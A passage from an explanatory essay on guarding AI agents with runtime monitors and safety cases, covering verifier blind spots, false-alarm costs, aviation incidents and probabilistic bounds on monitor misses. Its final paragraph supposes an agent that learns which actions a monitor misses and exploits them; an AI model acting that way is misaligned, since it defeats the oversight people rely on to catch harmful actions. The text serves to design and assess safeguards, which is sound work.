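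Sah and colleagues mainly blame the agents, which seldom found a permitted way forward after a rejection. That was a problem, but a verifier that uses the same model as the agent is also likely to miss the errors that the agent misses. They propose an exact check that every identifier in a tool call appeared earlier in another tool's results. This would stop the most common violation without relying on the model's judgement.

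Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest grade of certainty because it rests on one unreplicated study. Larger models may recover better. Agents can also recover well when exact checks explain each rejection, as in interwhen's telephone-support tests.

### Needless alarms

A verifier also introduces a risk that the system didn't have before, because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby include this risk by giving each kind of error a cost. For a monitor that watches a working system, the expected cost per year is at most

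*c*₁(*M*₁ + *f q*₁) + *c*₂(*M*₂ + *g q*₂).

Here *c*₁ is the cost of a missed violation, *f* is the number of violations by the main system per year, and *q*₁ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that makes it miss violations. For needless alarms, *c*₂ is the cost of each one, *q*₂ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that causes them, and *g* is the number per year if it does. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the yearly rates of the two kinds of error from parts that the system and monitor share, such as sensors.

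Suppose the purchasing agent drafts 10 forbidden payments a year that would cost $5,000 each. Without a guard, they cost $50,000 a year. With *q*₁ = 0.01 and nothing shared, the expected cost falls to $500. Suppose also that *q*₂ = 0.01 and that a guard with the second kind of flaw blocks 100 good payments a year. If each needless block leads to a $50 late fee, these blocks add an expected $50 a year. If each one instead holds up a factory at a cost of $5,000, they add $5,000, ten times the remaining expected cost of forbidden payments.

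In May 1997, a monitor's false alarm contributed to an emergency on American Airlines Flight 903. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as evidence of a fault in the aircraft's data system. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main flight displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor met its specification, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the reset. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a high probability of perfection is worth little if the monitored property is a poor sign of the danger.

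Some needless blocks are unavoidable because a guard may be unable to tell a safe situation from a dangerous one. Wan and colleagues measure the difference between two situations by their *total variation distance* δ, the largest difference between their probabilities of producing any given set of observations. If the guard permits an action with probability *u* when it is safe, it must also permit it with probability at least *u* − δ when it is dangerous, and only better observations can improve this limit. With δ = 0.1, a guard that permits an action 80% of the time when it is safe must permit it at least 70% of the time when it is dangerous.

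Needless alarms can also be more frequent in use than a developer intended. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots controlled by learned models. One monitor, set to raise false alarms in 5% of successful validation runs, raised them in 26.5% of test runs. Another had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but acting on its alarms still did more harm than good by the paper's estimate. Timing was part of the problem. Where the comparison was possible, every monitor gave its alarm after the last point at which intervention could have helped in more than half of the runs. (That point often came very early, so a late alarm doesn't always mean a slow monitor.)

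### Putting the numbers into a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with claims that each unwanted event happens no more often than people could tolerate, then breaks these claims down until tests, proofs or operating records can support them. For the purchasing agent, one claim might be that at most one task in 50,000 leads to a forbidden payment.

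If 3,000 randomly chosen tasks produce no violation, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.001 for *p*, provided that the tasks resemble real work and the agent doesn't adapt to the guard. The proof, a review of its assumptions and the absence of failures in testing support *q* = 0.01. The claim also depends on *C*, which covers problems such as a wrong entry in the approved list or a payment route that bypasses the guard. British nuclear assessors do not accept a value of *C* below 0.00001, however good the evidence, and a company has little reason to assume that its payment system is better analysed than a reactor. If *C* is 0.001, the total is about 0.001, and improving the proof makes almost no difference. The company would do better to check the list and restrict access to the bank account.

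Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a monitor check the claims of the safety case directly, because each component can meet its own requirements while the system is in danger. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel over Europe, although other tanks held plenty. A fault had stopped the fuel computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system used its output only if both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid needless alarms. A monitor that checked whether the fuel was properly distributed between the tanks could have given a much earlier warning.

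When a monitor is too complex for a claim of perfection, the safety case has to use measured error rates. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) bounds the probability that a calibrated monitor misses a fault by

δ₀ + 1/(*n* + 1) + TV,

where δ₀ is the target miss rate, *n* is the number of calibration cases, and TV is the total variation distance between faults in calibration and faults in use. With δ₀ = 0.05, *n* = 99 and TV = 0.1, the bound is 16%. More calibration data can shrink only the middle term. If the faults in use are entirely unlike those in calibration, TV is 1 and the bound says nothing.

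Al-Eryani reports that Kaczmarek (2026) treats a monitor as a sensor with a measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of delays, and derives a bound on the risk of failure over a fixed period. A simplified calculation, which is not Kaczmarek's formula, shows how misses, delays and false alarms each affect the risk. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours and meets an average of one hazard per 1,000 hours, so the expected number of hazards is 0.1. The monitor misses 2% of hazards and detects another 3% too late, which contributes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the risk. Suppose also that the monitor raises one false alarm an hour, that each false alarm triggers a switch to the fallback, and that one switch in 10,000 causes an accident. The 100 needless switches contribute 0.01, twice as much as the missed and late detections together. The total risk of about 0.015 is still much lower than the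 0.1 without a monitor.

Al-Eryani points out that a bound like Kaczmarek's depends on errors occurring at random. An adversary who controls the measurements can cause misses on purpose, and the measured rate then no longer predicts how often they will happen. The same is true of an agent that has learned which actions the monitor misses. A safety case for such an agent cannot rely on a miss rate from ordinary runs. It needs evidence that the monitor has no flaw the agent could exploit, or that other safeguards would limit the damage if the agent exploited one.
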